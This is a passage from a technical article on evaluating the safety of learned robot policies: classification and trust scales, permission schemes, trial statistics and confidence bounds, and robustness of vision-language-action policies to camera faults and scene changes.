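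The most interesting value for a safety engineer is the speed limit near people, which the newspaper calls a red line although it is only a recommendation. A lower speed reduces the energy of a collision. Agility's Digit 5, which weighs 129 kg, has a kinetic energy of about 65 J at 1 m/s and 16 J at 0.5 m/s. The limit does little about falls, which release far more energy however slowly the robot was walking.

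### Separate features instead of one class

The IEEE study group on humanoids considered a single scale and advised against it. The chapter on classification (Prather, Keller et al.) does not define "humanoid", because a narrow definition would exclude robots that people regard as humanoid and a broad one would be useless. It recommends classifying all robots by the same features and adding a few for humanoids later. It offers eleven example features as a starting point, ten of which have whole-number levels starting at 0.

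The features fall into three groups, and this grouping is more useful than most of the levels. Physical features, such as the number of arms and the type of locomotion, stay the same until somebody changes the hardware. Behavioural features, such as how the robot plans its steps or what it does after a fault, can change completely with new software. Application features include whether the robot meets trained staff, the general public, or children and patients. When a supplier delivers a new policy, an engineer can keep the physical ratings but has to recheck the behavioural ones. Moving the robot from a factory to a hospital changes the application features.

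At least one of the scales, the locomotion scale, supports a definite safety conclusion. Level 0 robots have a fixed base, and Level 1 robots move but remain stable when switched off. Level 2 robots have to balance actively, Level 3 robots also take steps, and Level 4 robots can hold on to things as they climb. Cutting the power to a robot at Level 2 or above does not put it in a safe state, so an engineer can tell from the level alone that an ordinary protective stop will not be enough.

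The scale for emergency stops and power failures is less successful:

| Level | Behaviour after an emergency stop, fault or power loss |
|---|---|
| 0 | Power to all components goes off immediately |
| 1 | Brakes take the energy out of the movement |
| 2 | The robot curls up, whatever is around it |
| 3 | The robot observes its surroundings and moves to a safe state |
| 3-1 | As 3, with enough reserve power for the joints if the main supply fails |
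| 4 | The robot always operates so that a failure or power loss endangers nobody |

Levels 0 to 3 describe a mechanism and Level 4 describes a result, so a light arm with brakes, bolted to the floor behind a fence, fits Level 1 by its mechanism and arguably Level 4 by its result. The chapter also rates a robot by the highest level it can reach, but for safety the engineer needs to know the lowest level to which a fault could reduce it. A humanoid that plans a careful retreat while its computer works would be rated Level 3, even if it collapses when the computer crashes.

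The scale for applied learning has a similar problem, because it combines how much of the behaviour comes from training with whether the training continues during operation. It runs from no learning at Level 0 to end-to-end learning at Level 4, and Level 3 is for a planning policy that continues to learn during operation. A VLA with fixed parameters turns images directly into movements, so it seems to belong at Level 4, above a robot that is still learning. For functional safety the order is reversed, because TR 5469 allows no learning during use wherever the AI can affect a safety function. The two properties need separate scales. The chapter presents all its levels as examples for a future standards committee, which could still make this change.

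### Trust: levels for a claim about one use

Yang and colleagues propose six levels of trustworthiness, T0 to T5. Each level applies to a claim that covers a particular system, task, environment, division of authority and body of evidence, so one robot can have different levels for different tasks.

| Level | What the evidence supports |
|---|---|
| T0 | Nothing beyond prototypes and selected demonstrations |
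| T1 | Narrow, largely predefined behaviour within independent physical limits, under constant supervision |
| T2 | Selected skills with monitoring, where a person may have to step in quickly |
| T3 | A complete task under validated conditions; the robot notices when they no longer hold and asks for help in time |
| T4 | Several tasks or combinations of skills; the robot handles a defined set of failures without immediate human help |
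| T5 | A claim that stays justified while tasks, models and conditions change under controlled procedures |

An assessor looks at five dimensions: capability, safety and remaining risk, the engineering of the whole system, the evidence, and the management of the robot in use. The level cannot be higher than that of the least well supported safety-critical dimension. If the packing arm deserves T3 for capability, T4 for its engineering and T3 for remaining risk, but its supplier has evidence only for T1 and procedures only for T2, the claim is limited to T1. Even with a better policy, the company would have to collect more evidence before the level could rise.

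This minimum rule is consistent with the Navigator's maximum rule. Fraunhofer takes the highest value because it is combining the demands of a job, while Yang and colleagues take the lowest because they are combining the support for a claim. In both cases the weakest element limits the result, just as a PL b component limits a whole stop chain to PL b. T1 also requires independent limits on speed, force and working space from the start, which is much closer to functional safety than a scale that adds protection only at the top level.

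A robot's level can also drop if evidence expires, monitoring fails, or an incident remains unexplained. The packing arm could lose T3 on the day a customer retrains its VLA, even if it works better than before, because the old tests don't cover the new parameters.

A weakness of the scale is that it combines the strength of a claim with its breadth. If a robot has loaded a press safely for ten years, with rated stops and complete records, there is very strong evidence that it can do one predefined task. Under the definitions, a guarded industrial sequence belongs at T1, and T4 requires several tasks or skill combinations. Yet Yang and colleagues also write that a narrowly capable industrial system could reach T4 in a tightly constrained domain, so an assessor could defend either level. The scale has no numerical thresholds that might settle the choice, and its developers leave these to later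 profiles for each field of use. They describe the hierarchy as an aid to analysis, not a certification scheme.

### Permission: one robot, one task, one site

*ARC* (Eide and Holt, 2026), short for Autonomous Robotics Compliance, also grades permission. It has three layers. In the first, a developer tests the AI model with ASIMOV-Agentic, a Google DeepMind benchmark for physical safety. In the second, an independent body scores the complete robot on eight dimensions with a scheme called CRAB. In the third, the operator of a site grants permission under a scheme called LEA. Wybe Labs, the company behind the paper, wrote both CRAB and LEA, so the paper's conclusion that robots need all three layers is also an argument for the company's own products.

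The paper's table comparing the layers shows this bias. The model's safety is listed as "partially" verifiable with ASIMOV alone, and adding CRAB does not change that entry. Adding LEA as well changes it to a full "yes", although LEA does not test the model. The entries describe what the company intends its layers to do and are not based on any trial.

The basic idea of LEA is nevertheless a good one. A grant binds one identified robot, one class of task and one site, because permission depends on where a robot works and who is nearby. The grant has an autonomy level from A0 (a person operates the robot remotely) to A5 (no limits or supervision), and LEA offers no route to A5. Two properties of the task and the robot cap the level:

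| Property | Highest autonomy level |
|---|---|
| Physical assistance to a person (C2) | A2, with live supervision |
| Clinical actions on the body (C3) | A1 |
| Policy frozen, or updated only in checked releases (LM0, LM1) | A4 |
| Policy learns on site (LM2) | A3 |
| Policy learns from a whole fleet (LM3) | A2, unless each site controls its updates |

Where both the contact cap and the learning cap apply, the lower one presumably decides. A robot that supports a resident who is walking and learns on site could reach A2 at most. Freezing its policy would not raise that limit, because the contact cap would still be A2. The environment also limits the grant, since evidence from a factory does not count in a care home, and evidence from a care home does not count in a private household. Unlike the IEEE example scale, LEA also separates what a policy can do from whether it keeps learning.

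Eide and Holt give the example of a robot that delivers meals in a care home. It starts with a provisional grant at A2, supervised autonomy. To earn A3, it must complete 400 supervised hours at that site with at most one intervention caused by its own behaviour, follow the fallback procedure correctly 98 percent of the time, and have no unresolved serious incidents. In the fallback procedure, the robot secures whatever it is holding, announces its status, withdraws, notifies the responsible person and waits. If its figures later worsen, the grant is suspended and automatically drops one autonomy level. Eide and Holt describe these numbers as proposals that have not yet been empirically validated, and whether 400 hours is enough evidence is a statistical question.

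That last rule deals with a weakness of one-off certification, but two other parts of LEA need work before a safety engineer could rely on it. The contact class records the closest contact that the task requires, but most injuries come from contact that the task doesn't require. A humanoid that carries crates through an empty-looking aisle would be in class C0 (no contact) but could still fall on somebody. Eide and Holt also state that capability stays the same from place to place while permission varies. This is wrong for a learned policy, whose success varies with the scene. Site-specific grants are still a sensible precaution, because the robot's capability can change between sites.

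### One number or a profile

The care-home example contains the clearest case against a single number. The robot's illustrative CRAB scores are 880 for situational awareness, 840 for planning, 910 for interaction, 790 for self-correction, 720 for generalisation and 850 for energy use. Adherence to safety limits gets 920 and transparency 870, and both count double. The weighted mean is

$$\frac{880+840+910+790+720+850+2\times 920+2\times 870}{10} = 857$$

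Eide and Holt set a minimum of 750 for generalisation in this example, so the robot passes only conditionally despite its good average. Even with a generalisation score of zero, its average would be 785, so Eide and Holt base authorisation on the separate scores. They also admit that CRAB does not yet have a complete scoring method, so nobody knows whether the gap between 720 and 750 is larger than the difference between two assessors' scores.

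Two jobs from the Navigator show a problem besides weights. Order picking requires levels 3, 2, 2 and 3, and basic maintenance requires 2, 3, 2 and 3. Both have a highest level of 3 and a sum of 10. But a robot that only just meets the requirements for picking lacks the manipulation skills for maintenance, and one that only just meets those for maintenance cannot move well enough for picking. No formula can put the two robots in a meaningful order, because neither is at least as good as the other in every domain.

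The arguments for a single grade are mainly practical. Contracts, insurance policies and regulations need a threshold, and "at least T3" is easier to enforce than a page of scores. With a profile, a manufacturer can also advertise its best score and omit the rest. Setting the overall grade to the lowest score prevents this. Performance levels show that a single grade can have an exact meaning, but they grade one function and, for its hardware failures, use one quantity with stated limits. Most scales for whole robots are not limited to one function and do not use such a quantity.

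| Scale | What it grades | How a level is assigned | What a level permits one to conclude |
|---|---|---|---|
| Navigator | 18 capabilities | Judgement for each; highest requirement sets the domain | Whether a robot is worth considering for a job |
| Wang and Sun | Generality | Descriptions of typical abilities | Roughly how varied its tasks can be |
| Chinese industry standard | Intelligence in four dimensions | Indicators and tests | How it compares with other robots under the same tests |
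| IEEE examples | Separate features | A definition for each level | For locomotion, whether cutting the power is safe |
| T0 to T5 | Support for one claim | Weakest safety-critical dimension | How far the evidence goes, once thresholds exist |
| LEA | Permission | Caps, supervised hours, incident record | What one robot may do at one site, if the operator adopts the scheme |

A single answer makes more sense once the job and site are fixed, because the engineer can then check the robot's profile against each requirement and answer yes or no. That answer changes with every customer, so a manufacturer cannot print it on a data sheet, but it can publish the profile, with the tests behind each value and the policy version tested.

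## How many trials a capability claim needs

A success rate in a robot's profile is hard to interpret unless the supplier states the task, the equipment, the number of trials, and what counted as success. *Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026) surveys 113 papers on learned control of robot hands. One paper counts a grasp as successful if the hand holds the object 10 cm above the table for 20 seconds, and another if it holds the object for half a second in a simulator. Two hands could each score 90 percent, one on each test, even if one drops most objects after a few seconds.

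### Tests for response robots

The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) and the standards body ASTM International dealt with this problem years ago for remotely operated robots that inspect bombs or search collapsed buildings. NIST's *Ground Robot Tests* lists four elements of each test: an apparatus that other laboratories can build cheaply, a script for the operator, a metric, and a definition of a fault. In a stair test, the apparatus is a staircase of known angle and width, the metric is the number of completed climbs, and a fault is anything that stops the robot from completing them, such as losing a track. The apparatus comes in three widths, and the buyer chooses one to match the workplace, regardless of the robot's size. For example, a robot that will search aircraft cabins has to work within 0.6 m of clearance.

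The pass rule in NIST's *Guide for Evaluating, Purchasing, and Training with Response Robots* is meant to establish 80 percent reliability with 80 percent confidence. A robot can pass after 10 repetitions without a failure. Otherwise, it continues and can still pass with at most one failure in 20 repetitions or three in 30. A robot that succeeds exactly 80 percent of the time has a $0.8^{10}$, or 10.7 percent, chance of passing after 10 repetitions. The chances to pass at 20 and 30 repetitions raise the total to 19.5 percent, just below the 20 percent that the confidence level allows.

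That holds for a single attempt, but developers may repeat a test as often as they like and withhold the failed attempts. Each retry must have 30 repetitions, and the same robot has about a 12 percent chance of passing each one. Over the first attempt and five retries, it has a 58 percent chance of passing at least once. The test form records the attempt number, so buyers should check it. The developer also supplies an expert operator, so the result estimates the robot's best performance.

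The required reliability is also modest. A sample form in the guide records a pass for a robot that lost a track, flipped over and dropped its camera during 30 repetitions. A bomb squad with a spare robot may accept that, but a warehouse could not accept a humanoid that falls over once in 30 trips past its staff. NIST lets the organisation paying for the tests set stricter thresholds.

### The proposed humanoid benchmark

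NIST's *Humanoid Robot Baseline Performance Benchmark*, a proposal from April 2026, extends this approach to humanoids. Its walking and handling tasks, most of them adapted from existing NIST tests, represent the minimum one would expect of any commercial humanoid. Some combine walking with handling, some take place in confined spaces, and some require a little reasoning about the scene. NIST plans to publish the apparatus designs and give a limited number of sets to US manufacturers and regional test centres. Manufacturers could then test their own robots or have NIST or a test centre do it.

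The benchmark was still at an early stage when The Robot Report published *NIST proposes a baseline performance benchmark for humanoid robots* (2026) at the end of May. NIST was recruiting participants and asking them whether the tasks were the right ones. Aaron Prather of ASTM International commented that there was still no agreed way to measure what humanoids can do, and that marketing videos had taken the place of one. The benchmark may only partly solve this problem, because NIST intends to publish aggregated results, so a buyer may not be able to look up a particular robot. It would also measure physical abilities, so a good result would not establish that a robot stops safely near people.

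### What a clean record rules out

Suppose a robot completes $n$ independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is $p$, the probability of such a record is $(1-p)^n$. The 95 percent upper bound is the failure rate at which this probability falls to 5 percent:

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

A robot with a higher failure rate would produce a clean record less than one time in twenty.

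| Trials without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 50 | 5.8% |
| 300 | 1.0% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% |

Each failure in the trials raises the upper bound on the failure rate. If the supplier of the packing arm based its claim of 98 percent success on 50 trials with one failure, that bound is 9.1 percent, so the true success rate could be as low as 91 percent.

Researchers more often report a two-sided interval, which has an upper and a lower limit. A common choice is the Wilson interval. For a measured success rate $\hat{p}$ and $z = 1.96$, its limits are

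$$\frac{\hat{p} + \frac{z^2}{2n} \pm z\sqrt{\frac{\hat{p}(1-\hat{p})}{n} + \frac{z^2}{4n^2}}}{1 + \frac{z^2}{n}}$$

*LLMs as MDP Designers* (2026) reports that five successes in ten trials give an interval for the success rate of 24 to 76 percent, and nine successes give 60 to 98 percent. *RoboLab* (2026), a simulation benchmark, recommends at least 100 trials for conclusions about a single task, which narrows the interval to about 10 percentage points on either side of a 50 percent success rate.

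All of these figures apply only if the trials are independent. *HolidayFactory 1.0* (2026), a benchmark of factory tasks in which nobody tidies up between jobs, warns that each job depends on the state of the scene after earlier jobs. If an arm packs 30 boxes in each of ten runs, a box that falls over early may spoil the next five. The tester then has ten independent runs and cannot count the 300 boxes as separate trials.

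### Three million hours

For a robot that works continuously, engineers count events per hour. At a constant rate $\lambda$, the probability of no event in $t$ hours is $e^{-\lambda t}$, so the 95 percent upper bound after $t$ clean hours is about $3/t$. To show that a robot has fewer than one dangerous failure in a million hours, a company needs

$$t = \frac{3}{10^{-6}\ \text{per hour}} = 3{,}000{,}000\ \text{hours}$$

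without a single one. That is about 340 years for one robot running day and night. A fleet of 1,000 robots that each work 4,000 hours a year would need nine months, but only if nobody changed the policy during that time. The Kuavo humanoids at ZhaoFeng had run for around 1,000 hours after a year. Even if nothing dangerous happened in that time, the upper bound is three dangerous failures per 1,000 hours.

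The three-million-hour trial measures how often the robot behaves dangerously, for example by swinging a knife towards the packer. If the cell has a protective stop, that behaviour is only a demand on the stop, not a failure of it. The PFHD used for performance levels measures how often a safety function becomes unable to act, whether or not anybody is nearby at the time. The trial result is therefore not a performance level, even though one failure in a million hours is also the boundary between PL c and PL d.

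Engineers calculate PFHD from component data, so nobody has to run a complete robot for centuries. That calculation covers random hardware failures, but a policy's errors are mostly systematic, so even three million failure-free hours would not give a policy a performance level. Such long records matter most for hazards that no independent function covers, such as a robot choosing a dangerous object. Where a well-designed stop already deals with the hazard, engineers can accept much weaker evidence about the policy.

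### Testing ARC's threshold

The same calculation applies to the threshold that Eide and Holt propose in ARC. A care-home robot would qualify for more autonomy after 400 supervised hours with at most 0.25 interventions per 100 hours, or one in total.

| Interventions in 400 hours | Measured rate per 100 hours | Upper bound per 100 hours |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 1.19 |

Even a trial with no interventions is compatible with a rate three times the permitted one. A robot that needs 0.75 interventions per 100 hours would pass about one time in five, while a robot exactly at the permitted rate would fail about one time in four. To show with 95 percent confidence that the robot does not exceed the permitted rate, the care home would need 1,200 hours without an intervention or about 1,900 hours with only one.

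ARC requires a 98 percent success rate for the fallback procedure. Demonstrating that rate takes 149 uses without a mistake, but a robot that works well may rarely need the procedure. After the robot earns its new level, ARC continues to monitor it, so evidence keeps accumulating, but fewer people are watching the robot by then.

### Trial numbers in robot research

Few research papers come close to these numbers. *PhAIL* (Arkhangelskiy, 2026) examined 13 recent papers on vision-language-action models and found that they typically used 10 to 20 trials per condition and that none reported confidence intervals. Abuelsamen's larger survey includes 89 papers that describe experiments on real robots, and 19 of these don't give the number of trials. Among the 39 that give a number per task or condition, the most common number is 10.

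Such small samples can't settle most comparisons. With 20 trials each, even two policies whose success rates differ by 20 percentage points are not statistically distinguishable. Gao and colleagues note that a gap between 60 and 70 percent may be noise at that number. Abuelsamen proposes 100 real trials to measure a single success rate and 57 matched pairs to compare two policies, with both policies in a pair starting from the same arrangement of objects. With additional tests on unfamiliar objects, comparing two policies on three tasks would take 942 trials, or about 16 hours at one minute each, before repairs and scoring. No one has carried out this protocol, and its numbers come from calculations that assume how often the two policies disagree.

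Scoring is another source of error. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026), a survey, reports that vision-language models used as judges tend to predict success when the images are ambiguous. Results for the same task also vary depending on who sets up the trials. The survey describes as a reasonable minimum one existing protocol in which each trial has a fixed time limit, an operator stands at the emergency stop throughout, and a person judges success from the physical result.

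### Comparing policies with fewer trials

A tester who compares two robot policies, checks the results after every trial and stops as soon as the difference seems significant will often find a difference that does not exist. Sequential tests correct for this. *Is Your Imitation Learning Policy Better than Mine?* (2025) describes a sequential test in which the tester fixes the permitted error rate and the maximum number of trials in advance, and a rule determines after each pair of trials whether to stop or continue. The paper reports that this method needs up to 32 percent fewer trials than comparable tests.

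Snyder, Badithela and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Success*, extended this idea to partial success. Their test keeps a running score $X$, which starts at 1 and changes after each pair of trials:

$$X_n = X_{n-1}\left[1 + \xi_{n-1}\,(r_{1,n} - r_{0,n})\right]$$

Here $r_{1,n}$ and $r_{0,n}$ are the shares of the task that the new and the old policy completed, and $\xi$ is a weight between 0 and 1 that the method sets using the results of earlier trials. If the new policy is no better, $X$ does not grow on average, and the probability that it ever reaches 20 is at most 5 percent. The tester can therefore stop when $X$ reaches 20 and conclude that the new policy is better. If $\xi$ stays at 0.5 and the new policy always completes 80 percent of the task and the old one 40 percent, $X$ grows by a factor of 1.2 per pair of trials and passes 20 after 17 pairs.

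On data from more than 4,500 real and 2,000 simulated trials, the method needed up to 70 percent fewer trials than tests with a fixed sample size and up to 50 percent fewer than sequential tests that record only success or failure.

Ranking several policies is harder because the number of pairs to compare grows quickly. Five policies form ten pairs, so an overall error rate of 5 percent leaves 0.5 percent for each comparison if the tester divides it equally. *AnyRank* (Badithela, Snyder and colleagues, 2026) reassigns a comparison's share of the error rate to the open comparisons once it is settled, and concentrates new trials where they are most likely to settle another. This saved up to half the real trials. Testers can also use simulations to choose which pairs to settle first, and a bad simulator makes testing slower but does not invalidate the error limit.

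Arkhangelskiy instead compares how long each policy takes to succeed, and counts an object lost outside the workspace or a safety stop as an infinite time. With 25 to 30 trials per object, this test distinguished two pairs of policies that success rates could not. He estimates that an ordinary test would need 600 to 1,500 matched pairs to detect a difference of 5 percentage points in success, though that is not quite the same task. His test also detects any difference in timing, including one that makes neither policy clearly better.

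These methods work well for developers who need to know which of two policies is better, but a safety engineer needs a limit on rare harmful events, which an average score can hide. For example, a policy that completes 95 percent of a task and then throws the last item across the room scores higher than one that stops halfway.

### Adding simulated trials

Simulated trials are cheap, but a simulator can be badly wrong about a particular policy. Abuelsamen cites a policy that succeeded in 6 of 50 simulated trials and 47 of 50 real ones on the same task. Badithela, Snyder and colleagues (2025), in *Reliable and Scalable Robot Policy Evaluation with Imperfect Simulators*, correct for such errors by recreating $n$ real trials in the simulator and running $N$ further simulations. In its simplest form, the estimate is

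$$\hat{\mu} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} f_j + \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(Y_i - f_i)$$

where $f$ is a simulated result and $Y$ a real one. Suppose the policy succeeds in 90 percent of the further simulations. In the recreated scenes, it succeeds 85 percent of the time in the simulator and 70 percent on the real robot. The simulator is 15 points too optimistic, so the estimate is 75 percent.

The method narrows the interval only if the differences $Y_i - f_i$ vary less than the real results. With 60 real trials and a correlation of 0.72 between real and simulated scores, it saved over 25 percent of the real trials. At a correlation of 0.59 it saved over 20 percent, and at about zero it saved none. Other researchers are trying to relax the method's requirements. *X4Val* (2026) trains a network to predict real results when nobody has recreated the real trials in a simulator, and *Betting for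 Sim-to-Real Performance Evaluation* (Mahboob, Chen and Weng, 2026) treats the estimation as a series of bets informed by simulation.

Savings of this size are useful for measuring an average success rate, but they are too small to make measuring rare events practical. If a company could save 25 percent of its hours in the same way, a test of three million hours would still take about 2.3 million. The confidence interval also depends on drawing the test scenes at random from the conditions the claim covers. Badithela and colleagues represented those conditions with about 120 objects, mostly toy kitchen items, so their interval applies to a workplace only if its objects are similar.

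### When the workplace differs from the test

Gao and colleagues note that statistical bounds of this kind do not establish that a policy will cope with changed conditions. Suppose a share $q$ of the scenes at work are of a kind that the test left out, while the rest match the test. Nothing is known about the policy in the new scenes, so it might fail in all of them. After $n$ clean trials, the upper bound on the failure rate at work is then

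$$(1-q)\,\frac{3}{n} + q$$

More trials shrink the first term but not the second. If 1 percent of the scenes are new, 3,000 trials without a failure give a bound of 1.1 percent, and three million give a bound of 1.0 percent.

Companies often discover the missing conditions only after they take a robot somewhere new. Understanding Robots' *Why testing robot models is even harder than testing LLMs* gives several examples. Fauna Robotics' robot walked well on almost every surface until it reached an extremely high-friction carpet. The company then bought a collection of carpets for its office. Fetch Robotics tested a warehouse robot in a simulation where people always went to the nearest robot. Real workers did not, which greatly affected the system's performance. Some of Agility's older robots occasionally shut down while crouching because a chip had shifted over time, which no test of a new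 robot would reveal.

Two laboratories running the same task may get different results. Norton (2025), in *Robotics Standards and Performance Measurement*, quotes the view that nobody can reproduce a robot setup exactly and that absolute scores are therefore meaningless. The proposed remedy is for each laboratory to run the other's method alongside its own and compare the rankings. This is sensible for researchers choosing a method, but an integrator needs to know how often the arm will fail in one particular cell, and can only find that out by measuring it there.

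A tester with a limited budget should vary the conditions before repeating them. *Active Real-World Factor-Based Evaluation for Generalist Robot Policies*, a 2026 study, describes a way to choose which camera angles, table heights and object positions to test within 100 real trials. For claims about unfamiliar objects, Abuelsamen calculates that a tester needs 93 different objects to estimate the success rate to within 10 percentage points. Testing the same ten objects hundreds of times would not be enough.

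For a known hazard, the engineer can also stage the dangerous situation. Suppose a knife appears on the packing table once every 1,000 hours. If the arm leaves the knife alone in 300 staged trials, the upper bound on the chance of a dangerous grasp is 1 percent per knife, or one dangerous grasp per 100,000 hours. Getting the same evidence by waiting for knives to appear by chance would take 300,000 hours. The staged trials have to include the kinds of knives, positions and instructions that occur at work, and they provide no evidence about hazards nobody thought to test, such as a glass bottle.

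## Behaviour that changes with the scene, the sensors and the model version

A robot arm controlled by a learned policy may work less well after somebody moves the camera above it, whereas an arm that repeats taught positions is unaffected. In one simulated test, moving the camera cut a policy's success rate from 95 to 4 percent, although the tasks and the arm stayed the same. A measured success rate can also stop being valid when a sensor fails unnoticed or when the manufacturer installs a new version of the policy.

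### Small changes to a familiar scene

Researchers often test VLAs on LIBERO, a set of simulated tabletop tasks such as putting a bowl on a plate. Many policies now complete more than 95 percent of them. Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, changed one thing at a time: the camera's viewpoint, the arm's starting pose, the wording of the instruction, the lighting, the background, the image noise or the layout of the objects. They tested ten policies, four of which appear here with their success rates in percent:

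| Policy | Original | Camera | Starting pose | Wording | Light | Background | Noise | Layout |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenVLA | 76.5 | 1.1 | 4.1 | 26.8 | 4.4 | 25.3 | 19.3 | 31.6 |
| OpenVLA-OFT | 97.1 | 59.7 | 37.2 | 81.5 | 85.8 | 92.4 | 76.7 | 77.1 |
| π0 | 94.2 | 15.8 | 6.6 | 61.0 | 79.6 | 78.5 | 79.4 | 70.4 |
| UniVLA | 95.2 | 4.3 | 50.3 | 71.8 | 59.1 | 80.0 | 25.3 | 34.3 |

The last three policies score within three points of each other in the original scenes, but their scores range from 4 to 60 percent when the camera is moved. A buyer could not have predicted this difference from the usual benchmark score. Part of the difference comes from the hardware, because OpenVLA-OFT also uses a wrist camera, whose view of the object stays the same when somebody moves the other camera. A version without the wrist camera scored only 16.8 percent.

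The layout results suggest that the policies had partly memorised positions. Several coped well with extra objects on the table but did much worse when the target object was in a new place. The fairly small losses from new wording are weak evidence that the policies can handle varied instructions, because OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on one group of tasks with no instruction at all.

Newer policies have overcome some of these weaknesses, but usually not all of them, and robustness to one kind of change is poor evidence of robustness to another. *From Pixels to Actions* (2026) reports that the model NEO-VLA reaches 94.5 percent with changed cameras but is not robust to every kind of change. The model in *ΔWAM* (2026) completes 98.2 percent of the original tasks and 96.2 percent with a new starting pose, but only 60.9 percent with a moved camera and 58.4 percent with a new layout. The policy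 in *RoboSeed* (2026), by contrast, scores 94.9 percent in changed light but 60.8 percent from a new starting pose. The model in *Decoupling the Declarative from the Procedural in Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) loses less than two percentage points when the light, background or noise changes, but falls to 9.8 percent when the camera moves.

Two benchmarks from late 2026 show that the gap remains. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* (2026) tested 17 policies on eight tasks with 22 changes made before the robot starts and 20 made while it works, such as moving the object or blocking the camera's view.

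| Policy | Original | Changed before the start | Changed during the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LingBot-VA | 98.5% | 68.7% | 81.8% |
| FastWAM | 97.8% | 55.9% | 70.1% |
| MolmoAct2 | 97.2% | 71.2% | 76.9% |
| π0.5 | 93.3% | 66.7% | 73.8% |

FastWAM beats π0.5 in the original scenes but does worse in both kinds of changed scene. In *LIBERO-MOR* (2026), success rates of 79 to 97 percent fell to between 40 and 63 percent. Policies kept on average a third of their original success rate when something hid part of the view, and less than half when their actions arrived late. The result for late actions matters to anyone who adds a safety filter or a slow radio link between the policy and the motors, since both can cause delay.

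Changes can also reduce success far more together than separately. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* describes two changes that left five policies with success rates of at least 69.6 percent when applied separately, but between 9 and 13 percent when combined. One policy, Cosmos, scored 87.5 percent under one change and 99.2 percent under the other. If the effects were independent, it would have scored about 87 percent with both, but it scored 12.9 percent. All five combined scores are close to 12.5 percent, or one task in eight, so the combination may have made most of the tasks impossible in the simulator. If so, the drop is weaker evidence about the policies than it appears.

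Extra training helps more with some changes than with others. *LIBERO-Pro2.0* reports that fine-tuning π0.5 on ten demonstrations for each of eight other tasks raised its success rate from 19.8 to 96.3 percent with an obstacle in the path, but only from 8.1 to 20.8 percent with a changed camera calibration.

All these scores come from simulators and from changes that researchers chose to be difficult, so none of them is an estimate of performance in a particular factory. They are more useful for identifying which conditions to control. An integrator can bolt the camera to the frame, make the arm return to a fixed pose before each job and install constant lighting. The operating domain can then set narrow limits on camera position, starting pose and lighting, and a technician can check that the workplace is still within them.

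### A black image and an old one

In *Blackout vs. Freeze*, Suh, Han and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when one of a robot's two cameras fails. They either blacked out the camera's image or froze it indefinitely on the last frame before the fault. The fault affected either the camera overlooking the scene or the one on the wrist, and began either at the start of the task or after the gripper had closed. They tested π0.5 and NVIDIA's GR00T in simulation, in versions with and without proprioception (readings of the robot's own position).

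Both faults sharply reduced task success, but a frozen image had worse physical consequences. These are the results for π0.5 with proprioception, over 150 simulated episodes per condition, when the wrist camera failed at the start:

| | No fault | Black image | Frozen image |
|---|---|---|---|
| Task completed | 95.3% | 21.3% | 0% |
| Time in contact with other objects | 2.0% | 1.4% | 19.5% |
| Episodes that moved another object by over 2 cm | 2.0% | 5.3% | 42.7% |
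| Episodes with over 100 N for a quarter of a second | 0% | 0% | 36.0% |
| Episodes that exceeded a joint's speed limit | 0% | 0% | 38.0% |

A black image often made the policy move less, whereas a frozen one kept it moving in response to an outdated scene. The direction of these movements hardly differed from normal during the first second, but between 2.5 and 4 seconds after the fault it had almost no relation to the direction the policy would have chosen with a working camera. The force threshold of 100 N is twice what a Class I arm can exert, so a rated force limit would prevent some of this harm. A real arm's controller might also block movements that exceed a joint's speed limit.

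When the wrist-camera image went black after the gripper had closed, π0.5 dropped the object in 4.0 percent of episodes, compared with 2.0 percent with a frozen image. Without proprioception, it dropped the object in 28.7 percent of episodes.

π0.5 was also tested on a real WidowX arm that had to put a block in a bowl. It succeeded in all ten trials with no camera fault, nine with a black scene image, five with a frozen scene image and none with either wrist-camera fault. In two of the nine successes with a black scene image, the arm touched something it should not have. Ten trials per condition are few, and the real arm did not clearly show the tendency to approach its joint limits. The wrist camera was as important as in simulation.

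Suh and colleagues also tried two remedies. They first blacked out a camera in 20 percent of the training examples, which raised success with a frozen scene image from 2.7 to 53 percent. They then tried replacing the policy's internal representation of the faulty image with an average from normal training images. With a black scene image, this led the policy to act more, although it had no more information about what was in front of the camera. Success rose from 22.7 to 64.7 percent, but the share of episodes in which the arm moved other objects doubled from 6.7 to 13.3 percent.

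### Why no failure rate covers a frozen image

A camera that only serves the policy is not part of a safety function, so its faults do not appear in any PFHD. Including the camera would solve only part of the problem, because an unusable image has several possible causes. A manufacturer can state a failure rate for a broken cable, but a software buffer that keeps sending the last picture is a systematic failure, and a box left in front of the lens is not a failure. In each case, the policy may receive an image in the correct format without any component reporting a fault.

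The engineer would also need to know how often a frozen image leads to a dangerous movement:

$$\text{dangerous movements per hour} = \text{frozen images per hour} \times P(\text{dangerous movement} \mid \text{frozen image})$$

Suppose the wrist image freezes once in 1,000 hours. If it always froze at the start of a task, the study's 36 percent figure would give one episode of strong, sustained force every 2,800 hours. If it always froze after the gripper had closed, the study's 2 percent figure would give one every 50,000 hours. The camera's manufacturer cannot put the probability that a freeze leads to such force on a data sheet, because it depends on the policy, the scene and the moment of the freeze.

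A fairly simple protection against the most dangerous version of this fault is for the camera to number its images, as PROFIsafe numbers messages, and for the robot to stop if no new number arrives in time. A time limit well under a second would stop the arm before its movements diverge much from normal. The check does not detect a blocked lens, and it fails if the faulty buffer gives each old image a new number.

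### Acting as if the job were done

A policy can also fail when its images are perfect. In *ReViP*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) call it "false completion" when a policy stops, or carries on with its routine, although the images show that it has not reached its goal. To provoke this on a real arm, they made the gripper close too early, beside a cup instead of around it. The arm's position readings then matched a successful grasp, but the cameras showed an empty gripper. In 46 of 50 trials, π0 still moved the empty gripper to the goal.

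When they hid the position readings, this happened in only 17 of 50 trials, but success in normal operation fell from 70 to 40 percent. Removing the readings is therefore not a good solution, because the policy needs them. Li and colleagues instead added a vision-language model that checks the progress of the task. On eight simulated tasks in which the object falls, changes places with a similar one or starts somewhere new, their system succeeded in 59 to 62 percent of trials, compared with 36 percent for the original π0. On the ordinary LIBERO tasks, π0 scores 94 percent.

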